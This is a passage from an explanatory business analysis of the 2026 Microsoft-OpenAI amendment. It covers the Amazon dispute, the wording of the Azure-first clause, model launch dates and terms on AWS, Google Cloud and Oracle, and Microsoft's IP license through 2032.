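As BTW Media points out, the $50 billion was Amazon's investment in OpenAI, which was separate from OpenAI's cloud purchases and from the distribution of Frontier. Microsoft had no evident right to stop Amazon from buying shares, but many headlines described the dispute as one over a "$50 billion cloud deal". Only the Stateful Runtime Environment raised the question of stateful access, though press accounts tended to treat it and Frontier as a single product.

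People who had spoken to leaders at both companies said OpenAI thought its contract allowed the Amazon arrangement and Microsoft disagreed. Microsoft never sued, and BTW Media found no court filing or ruling. The Information reported that Nadella and Altman met several times in the weeks before the April amendment. It also called the Amazon deal a "surprise", which seems to conflict with the claim that the agreements had always allowed for such deals. Both could be true if the contract allowed for them but Microsoft did not expect this one.

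The April amendment ended the dispute by letting OpenAI sell its API on any cloud. It left open whether the Amazon service was an API product, which no longer mattered.

### What OpenAI wanted

A narrower compromise could have allowed the Amazon service and left the rest of the API on Azure, but OpenAI had reasons to want more. The best documented is that many of its potential customers were on AWS. On April 12, two weeks before the amendment, Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote to staff that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had also "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Bedrock, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Businesses could already buy competitors' models through Bedrock.

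In the memo, Dresser called demand since the Amazon announcement "frankly staggering". The memo is a real internal document that several news outlets quoted, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's thinking than an anonymous remark. It is weaker evidence of demand, because Dresser was trying to motivate a sales force and the quoted passages contain no figures. GeekWire's fuller quotation also refers to "inbound demand", meaning inquiries about a product that customers could not yet buy.

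OpenAI needed sales to customers of the largest cloud provider, whom it would otherwise leave to its competitors. In March 2026, CNBC reported on a document for prospective investors in which OpenAI estimated its computing commitments through 2030 at about $665 billion. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion.

In the same document, which CNBC saw, OpenAI warned investors that it depended on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It said its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to find other partners. According to Claw Times, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that this was "a standard legal risk factor disclosure" and that similar language had been in place for years. The warning therefore shows that OpenAI saw the dependence as a risk, but not that the risk had become more urgent in early 2026.

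OpenAI's planned IPO probably added urgency. Turner reports that a court fight with Microsoft could derail it, at a time when OpenAI was already preparing for Musk's trial. If Microsoft had sued, investors would have had to judge a company whose main supplier was suing it over the right to sell its main business product. OpenAI filed for its IPO six weeks after the amendment, which fits this explanation, but neither company has said that the IPO drove the negotiations.

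Amazon's contract gave OpenAI another reason to settle. If the dispute had forced OpenAI and AWS to end their collaboration agreement, Amazon could have withheld any part of the $35 billion it had not yet invested. This follows from the text of the contract, but the collaboration agreement is not public, and a lawsuit alone might not have ended it.

### What Microsoft wanted

Microsoft has said less about its reasons, so they are harder to document. One common explanation is that it could not supply enough computing power, though there is no direct evidence that this is why it agreed to the April change. Lee (2025) wrote in *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Avoiding a Messy Breakup* that the old arrangement had become untenable because OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could build, and Nadella himself had complained of too few buildings with power. But Lee was explaining the October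 agreement, which had already let OpenAI rent machines elsewhere for everything except the API. By April a shortage could matter only for API traffic, which still had to run on Azure, and Microsoft may have been glad to see some of that traffic move.

Money is a more convincing explanation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales "in exchange for" ending exclusivity. The joint announcement confirms both changes but does not say that one was made in return for the other. Such a trade would have made sense for Microsoft, which had been giving OpenAI a share of its sales of models that no other cloud provider could offer through an API. Once Amazon could offer them too, Microsoft had good reason to want to keep all the revenue from its own sales.

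Microsoft also had less to lose from Amazon's sales than the talk of a lawsuit suggested. In the February statement, the companies said their revenue-share arrangement had "always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If a business bought an OpenAI product through AWS, Azure might lose a customer, but Microsoft would still collect a percentage of OpenAI's revenue from the sale.

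Suing could also have hurt Microsoft's own investment, because it owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI and a case might have delayed the IPO or cost OpenAI Amazon's money. Microsoft has not given this as a reason for settling. Even if it had won in court, it would have held the exclusive right to sell an API whose owner was looking for ways around the contract.

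## What does "ship first on Azure" require?

OpenAI has to launch its products on Azure before it launches them on another cloud, unless an exception applies. The companies worded that exception so oddly that journalists have reported it in different ways. Azure had GPT-5.5 more than five weeks before AWS customers could use it in production. It had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, about four days before AWS.

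### "Cannot and chooses not"

OpenAI and Microsoft both wrote that Azure gets OpenAI's products first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft is unable to support what the product needs and has also decided not to support it.

Several reports replaced the "and" with "or". Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* says the exception applies if Microsoft "cannot support the required capabilities or chooses not to do so", and Foley wrote "unable or unwilling". With "or", either condition alone is enough to free OpenAI, so the two versions give different answers when only one condition is met.

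| Can Microsoft support the product? | Has it chosen not to? | Result with "and" | Result with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Azure first | Azure first |
| No | Yes | OpenAI may launch elsewhere first | OpenAI may launch elsewhere first |
| No | No | OpenAI waits for Azure | OpenAI may launch elsewhere first |
| Yes | Yes | Azure first, though Microsoft won't carry it | OpenAI may launch elsewhere first |

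Suppose OpenAI builds an agent service that works only on Amazon's Trainium chips. Azure cannot run it, but Microsoft says it wants the service and will have a version working on its own chips in nine months. With "or", OpenAI can launch on AWS immediately, because Microsoft's inability to support the service is enough. With "and", OpenAI has to wait because Microsoft has not declined it, and the announcement sets no limit on the wait.

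In *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, Siegler reads the "and" literally and concludes that Microsoft still has a right of first refusal "of sorts". It would apply to product launches, unlike the right of first refusal on computing contracts that Microsoft gave up in October 2025. Siegler expects the "ship first" clause to cause a fight, perhaps over something built for Trainium or for Google's TPU chips. No such fight has become public so far.

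Read literally, the exception would not apply if Microsoft could support a product but refused to, perhaps because it competed with one of Microsoft's own (the last row of the table). OpenAI would still have to launch the product first on Azure, so Microsoft could keep it off every cloud by refusing it. OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed to that. A more sensible reading is that the exception applies when Microsoft cannot currently support the product and, when asked, declines to add what is missing. This reading keeps the "and" and fits Siegler's interpretation, but it is a guess, because outsiders know the contract only from a one-sentence summary.

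### What the wording leaves open

The companies did not say how long Azure's lead must last. A one-hour lead would satisfy the ordinary meaning of "first", and a simultaneous launch on Azure and AWS might too, since "first" can include a tie.

The phrase "on Azure" is also unclear. It could mean that Microsoft sells the product there or that the product runs on Microsoft's machines. OpenAI's own API had to run on Azure until April 2026. If it still runs there, OpenAI could argue that releasing a model through its own API puts the model on Azure, even if Microsoft isn't selling it.

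"Product" could mean a new generation of models, a minor update or a single feature. The hardest case is Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, which grew out of the February deal with Amazon. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) announced it on April 28, one day after the amendment. If the service is an OpenAI product, it seems to have shipped first on AWS, and the companies must have thought the exception covered it or agreed to leave it out. If it is an Amazon product that uses OpenAI's models, the clause does not apply. The second explanation is simpler, but it would give OpenAI an easy way around the clause, because OpenAI could build a new service with another cloud provider and let that provider brand it.

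"Capabilities" is vague too. The term presumably covers a special chip or a security certification. It might not cover having enough machines, since Microsoft could have the capability but too little capacity. Yet a shortage of machines is the problem OpenAI has complained about most.

The companies also did not say who decides. Microsoft can determine whether it "chooses not to", but the two companies could disagree about whether it "cannot", which is a question of fact. The October 2025 agreement sent that kind of question about AGI to a panel of independent experts, but the April announcement does not mention a panel for deciding what Microsoft "cannot" do.

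### What "primary cloud partner" adds

The same sentence calls Microsoft OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". No public source defines the phrase in measurable terms, such as a minimum share of OpenAI's spending or computing.

Azure is not clearly OpenAI's "primary" cloud by committed spending. By early 2026 OpenAI had committed about $280 billion to Azure, $300 billion to Oracle and $138 billion to AWS. These contracts run for different periods, so the totals are only roughly comparable. "Primary" may well mean instead that OpenAI's products launch first on Azure, in which case the word adds nothing to the rest of the sentence.

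The last time OpenAI made Azure its primary cloud, it still went to Google for its Dota 2 servers the following year.

The end date of the Azure-first clause is uncertain as well. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reported that Azure would remain the primary cloud partner through 2032. In the announcement, the companies gave that date only for Microsoft's license. They also gave an end date for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but none for the primary partnership or the Azure-first clause.

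### Launch dates since the amendment

The companies' release notes show how OpenAI has behaved under the clause. OpenAI sells each generation of models in several versions, such as Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in ability and price. The dates below are for general availability, when ordinary business customers can use a model in live work. Before that, a cloud provider often runs a limited preview for selected customers.

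| Model | OpenAI's own API | Azure | AWS | Azure's lead over AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (released just before the amendment) | April 24 | About April 24 | June 1 | About 38 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 9 | July 9 | By August 17 | At most 39 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Probably September 4 | September 8 | About 4 days |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Unclear | September 22 | By November 1 | At most 40 days |
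| GPT-6.1 Sol | Unclear | About September 29 | By November 1 | At most about a month |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | October 26 | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | November 17 | Unclear | Unclear |

Google Cloud has no column because it is unclear when OpenAI's models launched there. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* page linked to guides for using its models on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock.

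The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which Microsoft began offering to Azure customers in a limited access program on September 3. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) seem to have changed "limited access" to "generally available" in Microsoft's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, by the next day, judging by the page's address and last edit time. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) is dated September 8, so Azure was first by about four days. Readers of OpenAI's launch post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, might not have guessed this, because it says the model will arrive "through the OpenAI API and AWS" and doesn't mention Azure in that sentence.

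GPT-5.5 had a longer gap, but the clause can't explain all of it. OpenAI released the model three days before the amendment, when the API still had to stay on Azure. AWS opened its limited preview of "the latest OpenAI models", probably including GPT-5.5, on April 28, and made the model generally available on June 1, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). AWS was running OpenAI's frontier models for its customers for the first time, so it may have needed the five weeks between preview and general availability.

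GPT-5.6's arrival on AWS is harder to date. Microsoft (2026) made the model available on Azure on July 9, the day OpenAI released it. On August 17, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) announced more ways to call the model. The word "expands" suggests that AWS customers already had some access, possibly for weeks.

That notice points to a second kind of lead that launch dates don't show, which is availability in more regions. Cloud providers group their data centers into regions, and a customer may need a model in a particular one for speed or because of rules about where data can go. Microsoft offered GPT-5.6 across 28 regions "from day one". AWS didn't let customers spread GPT-5.6 requests over several regions until August 17, more than five weeks later. When GPT-5.5 became generally available on AWS, it was in a single US region, according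 to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026) reported that Canadian customers could use seven OpenAI models through AWS by November 1. GPT-6.1 Terra, which had been on Azure for six days, was not among them, though AWS may have offered it in other countries.

Specialized models may have followed a different order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it trained for security work, to approved customers on August 7, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Amazon had it on Bedrock four days later. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) announced the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, for eligible AWS customers. It is unclear whether or when Azure got either model. If AWS got them first, either the exception applied or the companies do not treat restricted models as products that must ship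 on Azure first.

None of the dated general releases reached AWS before Azure. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Terra each reached Azure and OpenAI's own API on the same day, so Azure did not come first there either. Microsoft and OpenAI evidently accept same-day releases on Azure and OpenAI's API, but we can't infer from this whether they would accept them on Azure and AWS.

It is also hard to say how much of Azure's lead comes from the contract. Microsoft had served OpenAI's models for years before AWS began, and would probably have been faster for a while even without the clause. The four-day gap in September could be the delay the contract requires or the time AWS needed. If AWS keeps getting faster and still launches a few days behind Azure each time, the contract will be the more likely explanation.

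### Is the clause worth much to Microsoft?

Microsoft advertises early access, writing in its GPT-5.6 announcement that customers consistently tell it that "access to new models matters as much as model quality". OpenAI now replaces its models so often that a few weeks can be a large part of the time a model is its newest. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest main model for 76 days, until GPT-5.6 replaced it on July 9, and AWS customers could use GPT-5.5 in production for only the second half of that time.

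A four-day lead matters much less. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about 74 days after GPT-6 Astra reached Azure, so AWS customers missed about 5 percent of that period. The insurance company from the earlier example would not move its records from AWS to Azure to get a model four days sooner, since it would probably spend longer than that testing the model before using it on customers' claims.

The wait does not seem to have hurt sales on AWS much. OpenAI said in its December 1 announcement that, in less than six months on Bedrock, its models had grown faster there than any other provider's. OpenAI gave no figures, and fast growth is easier from zero, so this is weak evidence of how much it sells. Still, it suggests that plenty of AWS customers were willing to wait for Azure to go first.

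The better case for the clause is that it limits what OpenAI can offer Microsoft's rivals. Amazon is now a major investor in OpenAI and would presumably like to get a new flagship model a month before anyone else. OpenAI can't sell it that head start while the clause applies. If the "and" means what it appears to mean, OpenAI also has to talk to Microsoft before launching anything that only a competitor's cloud can run, which gives Microsoft early warning and some bargaining power. This protection is probably worth more than the few days' lead, but it would be worth much less if OpenAI can avoid the clause by launching a product under Amazon's name.

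## Where can customers now buy OpenAI's models, and on what terms?

By early December 2026, businesses could buy OpenAI's models for production use from AWS, as well as from Azure and OpenAI itself. Google Cloud had also announced the models, but seems to have offered them only to invited customers for testing. OpenAI had also arranged for Oracle's customers to pay for its models with Oracle credits, though it is unclear whether those sales have begun.

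AWS matched OpenAI's own prices when it started selling the models. The benefit to customers of buying there was that they could pay with money they had already committed to spend with Amazon and keep their data where it was.

### AWS: a preview in April, full sales in June

On April 28, the day after the amendment, AWS and OpenAI launched three products on Amazon Bedrock, all as limited previews. Customers could call OpenAI's models from their own software, use OpenAI's Codex agent to write and check code, or give longer jobs to Bedrock Managed Agents, which grew out of the disputed February deal. The launch did not include ChatGPT.

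OpenAI and AWS gave slightly different accounts of which models were available on Bedrock on the first day. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was launching GPT-5.5, then its best model. But AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told a San Francisco audience that GPT-5.4 was available in preview immediately and GPT-5.5 was "coming soon", according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Garman's account is more specific, so preview customers probably started with GPT-5.4.

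AWS applied its usual security controls to the models. A bank on AWS can decide which employees may use a model, keep the traffic off the public internet and log the requests, with the same tools it already uses for its databases. Codex runs on a developer's computer, but the developer sets it to send its requests to Bedrock instead of OpenAI, and Amazon's machines then process the data. Managed Agents gives each agent its own identity and a log of its actions, so a company can trace what it did.

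On June 1, AWS made GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex generally available. Customers could therefore build and deploy their own agents on OpenAI's models. The release did not include Managed Agents, the ready-made service that had prompted talk of a lawsuit, and AWS's page for that service has carried the label "Preview".

According to OpenAI, the June launch also covered GovCloud, a separate set of AWS data centers for US government work. The October 2025 agreement had already let OpenAI sell its API to national security customers on any cloud, so the new customers were mostly civilian agencies and government contractors.

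AWS has since added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra in September. AWS customers can give that model up to 1 million tokens (word fragments) at a time, or roughly 750,000 English words. They can also set ChatGPT Work, a workplace version of ChatGPT, to use the model on Bedrock. AWS commits in its documentation to keeping GPT-6 Astra available until at least September 8, 2027, which matters to customers such as banks that spend months testing a model before using it on customers' accounts.

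### Google Cloud: announced in October, still in preview

Google's launch came almost six months after Amazon's. On October 21, OpenAI announced that its models and Codex were coming to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalog of AI models. Customers buy them through the Google Cloud Marketplace, where Google also sells other companies' software. The first models offered were GPT-6 Astra, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and the fast, low-cost GPT-6 Luna.

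Only customers whom Google had approved could use OpenAI's models in Google Cloud's Model Garden. They could develop software and test it internally, but could not use the preview in production, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). For example, a bank could have tried GPT-6 Astra on last year's complaints, but could not have used it to answer a new one.

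OpenAI and Google also planned to offer OpenAI's models "soon" in two Google products, the programming tool Antigravity and the Gemini Agent, according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), a news site's summary of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI planned to make the models generally available in Model Garden "in the coming weeks".

OpenAI's GPT-6 models had probably not fully launched on Google Cloud by late November. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* run to November 23 and have no entry for them, though they record the general release of xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 over the same weeks. The notes are incomplete, since they also omit the OpenAI preview, but it would be odd to leave out a full launch. OpenAI's guide to using its models on Google Cloud doesn't prove there was one, since preview customers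 would also have needed a guide.

Google has been less careful about the distinction in its marketing. Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* calls Google "the only hyperscale cloud provider" with access to all three leading closed models, those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, most customers had to fill out a form to request access to OpenAI's models.

### Committed spend

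Large companies often promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider over several years, called their committed spend, in return for a discount. If they spend less, they generally have to pay the difference.

Suppose a bank has committed to spend $300 million on AWS over five years and wants to spend $40 million on OpenAI's models in the same period. The $40 million counts toward that commitment if the bank buys the models through AWS, but not if it buys them through Azure, which would require a separate budget.

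How much the bank saves depends on what else it buys from AWS:

| Where the bank buys $40 million of OpenAI usage | Total cost if it needs $260 million of other AWS services | Total cost if it needs $300 million of other AWS services |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $300 million | $340 million |
| Azure | $340 million, including $40 million to AWS for services it never used | $340 million |

In the middle column, the bank was going to fall $40 million short of what it had promised to spend on AWS. Buying OpenAI's models through AWS fills that gap, so they cost the bank nothing extra. In the right-hand column, the bank would have kept its promise anyway, and it pays the same total on either cloud. Buying through AWS still lets it avoid negotiating a new contract and putting another supplier through a security review, which can take a large bank months.

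Before April 2026, customers could put unused cloud commitments toward OpenAI's models only on Azure. A bank with an unused AWS commitment therefore had a good reason to try Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock instead. This was probably a large part of Dresser's complaint about the Microsoft partnership in April.

OpenAI wrote in April that "eligible customers" could apply their use of Codex to an AWS commitment, but didn't explain who was eligible. Google also counts OpenAI purchases toward customers' Google Cloud commitments and its Flexible Savings Plans. These plans give customers lower prices per token, across different companies' models, if they commit to spending a certain amount each month (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*).

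Committed spend can also replace one dependence with another. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, sees a general shift toward using several models and suppliers "to reduce lock-in risks". The bank in the example no longer needs Microsoft to get OpenAI's models. But it has moved another $8 million a year onto its AWS bill and will probably commit to spending more with Amazon when the contract comes up for renewal.

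### Selling a model and running it

A cloud marketplace is like an app store for business software. The cloud provider lists another company's product and adds the charge to the customer's bill, but the product may run somewhere else. A cloud provider can also run a model on its own machines, as AWS does on Bedrock. Both arrangements can count toward committed spend, so they may look the same to the bank's finance department. The difference will matter to its security department, because the arrangement determines which company receives the bank's documents.

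Google's sales of Claude show how easily customers can confuse the company that sells a model with the company that runs it. Since October 22, Google Cloud has offered two versions of Claude, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Google manages one. Anthropic runs the other and processes customers' data, but customers still sign in with Google credentials and Google bills them.

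AWS has been the clearest about who runs OpenAI's models for its customers. It runs them on its own Bedrock system and handles the data there. Google sells the models through its marketplace and hosts them on dedicated Google machines. Digital Matters points out that neither Google nor OpenAI has said who operates the serving software, which passes each request to the model and returns the answer. It could be OpenAI's engineers or Google's staff. A bank would want to know this before sending loan files, because it affects who could see them if something went wrong.

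Oracle's arrangement looks more like simple resale. On June 10, OpenAI (2026) announced that Oracle's customers would be able to spend eligible Universal Credits, Oracle's form of committed cloud spending, on OpenAI's models and Codex "in the coming weeks". DataCenterNews' *OpenAI & Oracle to offer models on OCI Marketplace* (2026) describes the offer as API access to models such as GPT-5.5, bought through Oracle's marketplace. OpenAI did not announce that Oracle would run the models for these customers, so their requests probably go to OpenAI's own API. Some requests might still run on Oracle's hardware, since OpenAI rents a great deal of it, but OpenAI would handle the data.

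### How the offers compare

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for live work? | Yes | Yes, since June 1; Managed Agents apparently still in preview | Apparently not by November 23 | Announced June 10; start of sales unconfirmed |
| OpenAI models | Includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Includes GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Models such as GPT-5.5 |
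| Price | By usage | Same as OpenAI's own rates at the June launch | Not published | Not published |
| Regions | 28 for GPT-5.6 at launch | One US region reported for GPT-5.5 at launch; more since | Not published | Not published |
| Who runs the models? | Microsoft | AWS | Google's machines; operator of the service not stated | Probably OpenAI |

AWS charges per token, with no fee per employee. AWS's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* presents this as a way to start small, since a team that tries Codex for a week pays only for that week's use. AWS promised to match OpenAI's rates when it was selling GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it is unclear whether the promise extends to every later model. Google has published no prices, so customers cannot yet compare its rates with OpenAI's.

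The data controls are also hard to compare, because Google has announced several that it doesn't yet offer. Google promises that prompts and answers will stay within boundaries the customer sets and will never be used to train foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many products. It plans to add an option for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of a request after answering it, and Confidential Compute, which protects data while it is being processed. Banks and hospitals often require controls like these, so the preview may not be much use to them, even for testing, unless they test with invented records.

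AWS processes requests within the region the customer selects, which helps companies that by law must keep data in a particular country. But a customer who stays in one region can use only the models AWS offers there and has to compete for that region's machines. AWS also has an option to spread requests over several regions, though a bank with strict rules about location would have to check where its requests could go before turning it on.

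In describing the June launch on AWS, OpenAI wrote that its models were available in "both Commercial and GovCloud regions". This made the coverage sound wider than it was, because GPT-5.5 reportedly started in only one region. GovCloud customers may therefore have started with GPT-5.4.

An American bank with its records on AWS gives up little by using Bedrock, though it has to wait a short time for some new models. A company in a country where AWS doesn't yet offer the model it wants may still be better off with Azure. By late November, the amendment had changed very little in practice for companies on Google Cloud, except those Google had invited to the preview.

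### How much have the other clouds sold?

Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has published sales figures. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, reported in October that neither company had quantified the extra business from their arrangement. OpenAI also gave no figures in its December 1 statement about growth on Bedrock. Google had little to report because it was offering only a preview.

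OpenAI reported that more than 4 million people used Codex each week in late April, and more than 5 million did by the time it became generally available on AWS. These figures cover all Codex users, however they pay. The increase also came while AWS was offering Codex only as a limited preview, so we can infer almost nothing from it about demand on AWS.

Most of the customers the companies quoted were still considering OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's June announcement, the design software company Autodesk said its teams were "evaluating" the models and Codex on Bedrock, and the drug company Amgen welcomed a new path "to explore". Box, which stores companies' documents, said in October that it "will be able to" offer OpenAI's models to its customers through Google Cloud. None of the three said how much it planned to spend.

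Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that many Google Cloud customers want to use OpenAI's models without moving their data. That is plausible, and Dresser made the same point about AWS customers in April, but both were describing interest rather than purchases. Sales figures from AWS could also overstate new demand, because some of those customers would already have been using OpenAI's models through Azure or OpenAI's own API. If the bank in the example had been paying Microsoft $8 million a year and moved that spending to AWS, Amazon would report $8 million of new sales, but use of OpenAI's models would not have grown.

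## What may Microsoft do with OpenAI's technology until 2032?

Through 2032, Microsoft may run OpenAI's models on its own machines, adapt them and build them into its own products, without paying OpenAI for each use. It can probably also use OpenAI's technology to develop its own models, within a limit the companies have not disclosed. The April 2026 amendment allowed OpenAI to give other companies the same rights but, as far as outsiders can tell, took none away from Microsoft.

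### What the license covers

Most of the public detail about the license dates from October 2025, because the companies wrote only two sentences about it in April. The table compares the terms OpenAI published in October with the April announcement.

| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Restated, but now non-exclusive |
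| Models built after AGI | Included, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Not mentioned |
| Research IP | Until the expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Model architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code | Microsoft keeps its rights; no separate end date | Not mentioned |
| IP for data center hardware and software | Microsoft keeps its rights; no separate end date | Not mentioned |
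| OpenAI's consumer hardware | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, alone or with other companies | Not mentioned |
| Building AGI with OpenAI's IP | Compute thresholds apply until AGI is declared | Not mentioned |

Inference code runs a finished model, while fine-tuning code trains it further on new examples. With both, plus the architecture and weights, Microsoft could fine-tune one of OpenAI's models on thousands of well-made spreadsheets and run the result inside Excel on chips Microsoft designed. A business that only calls the API never receives the weights, so it can adapt a model only in the ways OpenAI or a cloud provider offers.

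The exclusion of consumer hardware presumably stops Microsoft from copying a device that OpenAI sells to the public, but whether it also covers the software inside is less clear. If OpenAI also sold the device's model through its API, Microsoft would have a strong claim to it as an ordinary model. A model that ran only on the device would be harder to classify.

On Microsoft's April 29 earnings call, Nadella told analysts that the company had a frontier model "with all the IP rights" until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it" (Microsoft, 2026). He implied that Microsoft had lost nothing in April, but he was giving a short answer to a question about the new deal, and "all" can't be literally true if the research rights still expire by 2030.

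### Why research IP expires sooner

OpenAI and Microsoft defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft can use a finished model if it has the weights, but the weights don't show how OpenAI chose the training data, which experiments failed, or how to build the next model. If the October dates still hold, Microsoft will lose its right to these methods at least two years before its license to the models ends.

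Research IP also includes models "intended for internal deployment or research only", so Microsoft's rights to those models end on the earlier date. If OpenAI built a model in 2031 to help its own researchers, Microsoft would have no right to it unless OpenAI put it on the market. Since OpenAI decides what to release, it has some control over which deadline applies. This would matter most if OpenAI kept its best models inside the company for long periods.

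Even while the research rights last, Microsoft depends on OpenAI to explain its methods. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarizes reporting from before the October agreement, describes a dispute over this. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, complained for weeks to Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that OpenAI wasn't meeting its contractual obligations. OpenAI reportedly shared information selectively, so Microsoft's teams had difficulty understanding "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The account comes from unnamed sources and gives mostly Microsoft's side. Still, the problem is plausible, because know-how spread across hundreds of researchers is harder to hand over than a file of weights.

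### What Microsoft lost with exclusivity

Microsoft's rights are no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now let competitors use the technology as Microsoft does. Google, for example, could obtain the weights of an OpenAI model with OpenAI's consent, modify them and build the modified model into its own office software.

Neither OpenAI nor any other company had announced such a license by early December 2026. The deals with AWS, Google and Oracle are mainly about selling access to OpenAI's models. AWS runs the models on its own machines, so it must hold the weights in some form, but hosting a model for customers doesn't imply a right to change it or use it in one's own products.

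Two arrangements resemble an IP license, though the companies have not called either one that. In February, Amazon and OpenAI agreed that Amazon's teams would adapt OpenAI models for Amazon's own customer-facing products, and in October Google planned to offer OpenAI's models inside its programming tool and its Gemini Agent. In both cases, a rival of Microsoft builds OpenAI's technology into something it sells under its own name. It is unclear whether Amazon's teams can access the model weights or must work through a service that OpenAI controls. Amazon's arrangement would have been harder than Google's to reconcile with an exclusive license, but the April change removed that difficulty, whatever form the arrangement takes.

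OpenAI will probably never grant a second license as broad as Microsoft's. It agreed to the original in 2019, when it had no product and needed a supercomputer. Today it earns its money by selling access to its models, and a company that had the weights would have little reason to buy access. A narrow license, covering one model for one purpose, seems much more likely. The October agreement also allows OpenAI to release the weights of some models to everyone.

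### What "royalty-free" means for Microsoft's costs

A royalty is a payment for using someone else's property, usually charged per use or as a share of sales. On the April 29 call, Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the intellectual property from its partnerships was "free to us for a long time" and that using it helped Microsoft's profit margins. Asked later about the new OpenAI terms, she connected "royalty free" with the end of Microsoft's revenue-share payments, which had worked like a royalty. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, made the same connection in its account of the call.

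Microsoft got the license in return for investing billions of dollars, and it pays for the chips, buildings and electricity that run the models. Once it has a model, each extra request costs it only the computing.

This matters for products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work with a list price of $30 per user per month. Suppose that answering one employee's requests for a month with a large OpenAI model takes $6 of computing. This figure and those below are invented.

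| Model that answers the requests | Computing | Payment to the model's owner | Total cost to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, with a 10 percent royalty on the $30 price | $6 | $3 | $9 |
| OpenAI's, royalty-free | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| An outside supplier's, bought by use | Included in the supplier's price | $11 | $11 |
| A smaller model that Microsoft owns | $2 | $0 | $2 |

Microsoft has not disclosed the royalty rate it used to pay, or whether it paid royalties on Copilot subscriptions, so the saving may be larger or smaller than in the first two rows. According to Directions on Microsoft, many customers get 20 to 40 percent off the list price. That leaves Microsoft with $18 to $24 per user, so even a few dollars saved would be worth having.

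The license also helps Microsoft reduce the amount of computing its products need. Nadella told analysts that Microsoft was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower its costs, and gave two examples. The first was multi-step retrieval with Work IQ, the part of Copilot that finds relevant emails, documents and meetings. If an employee asks what the company promised a supplier, the system may have to find the supplier's name in one email, use it to search for the contract, and then check whether a later message changed the terms. The second was Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes longer reports. Microsoft made it reason more about complicated requests than simple ones, so an easy question uses less computing than a hard one. Nadella said this made Researcher faster and more accurate.

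He didn't say whether Microsoft had changed the models' weights in either case. Any API customer could do some of this by writing software around an unmodified model.

The benefit of the license is clearer in how Microsoft runs the models. On the same call, Nadella reported that Copilot's most-used models could handle 40 percent more work on the same equipment because of changes in software and hardware. That would cut the machine cost of each request by about 29 percent. By the July 29 call (Microsoft, 2026), the throughput of Copilot's workloads had risen fourfold since the start of the year, though part of that gain may have come from switching to smaller models. Microsoft was also running OpenAI's models on its own Maia 200 chip, which it said delivered 30 percent better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centers. Moving a model to an unfamiliar chip requires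 the model's weights and usually a lot of work on its inference code, and the license gives Microsoft both the weights and the code.

### Why replace a model that is free to use?

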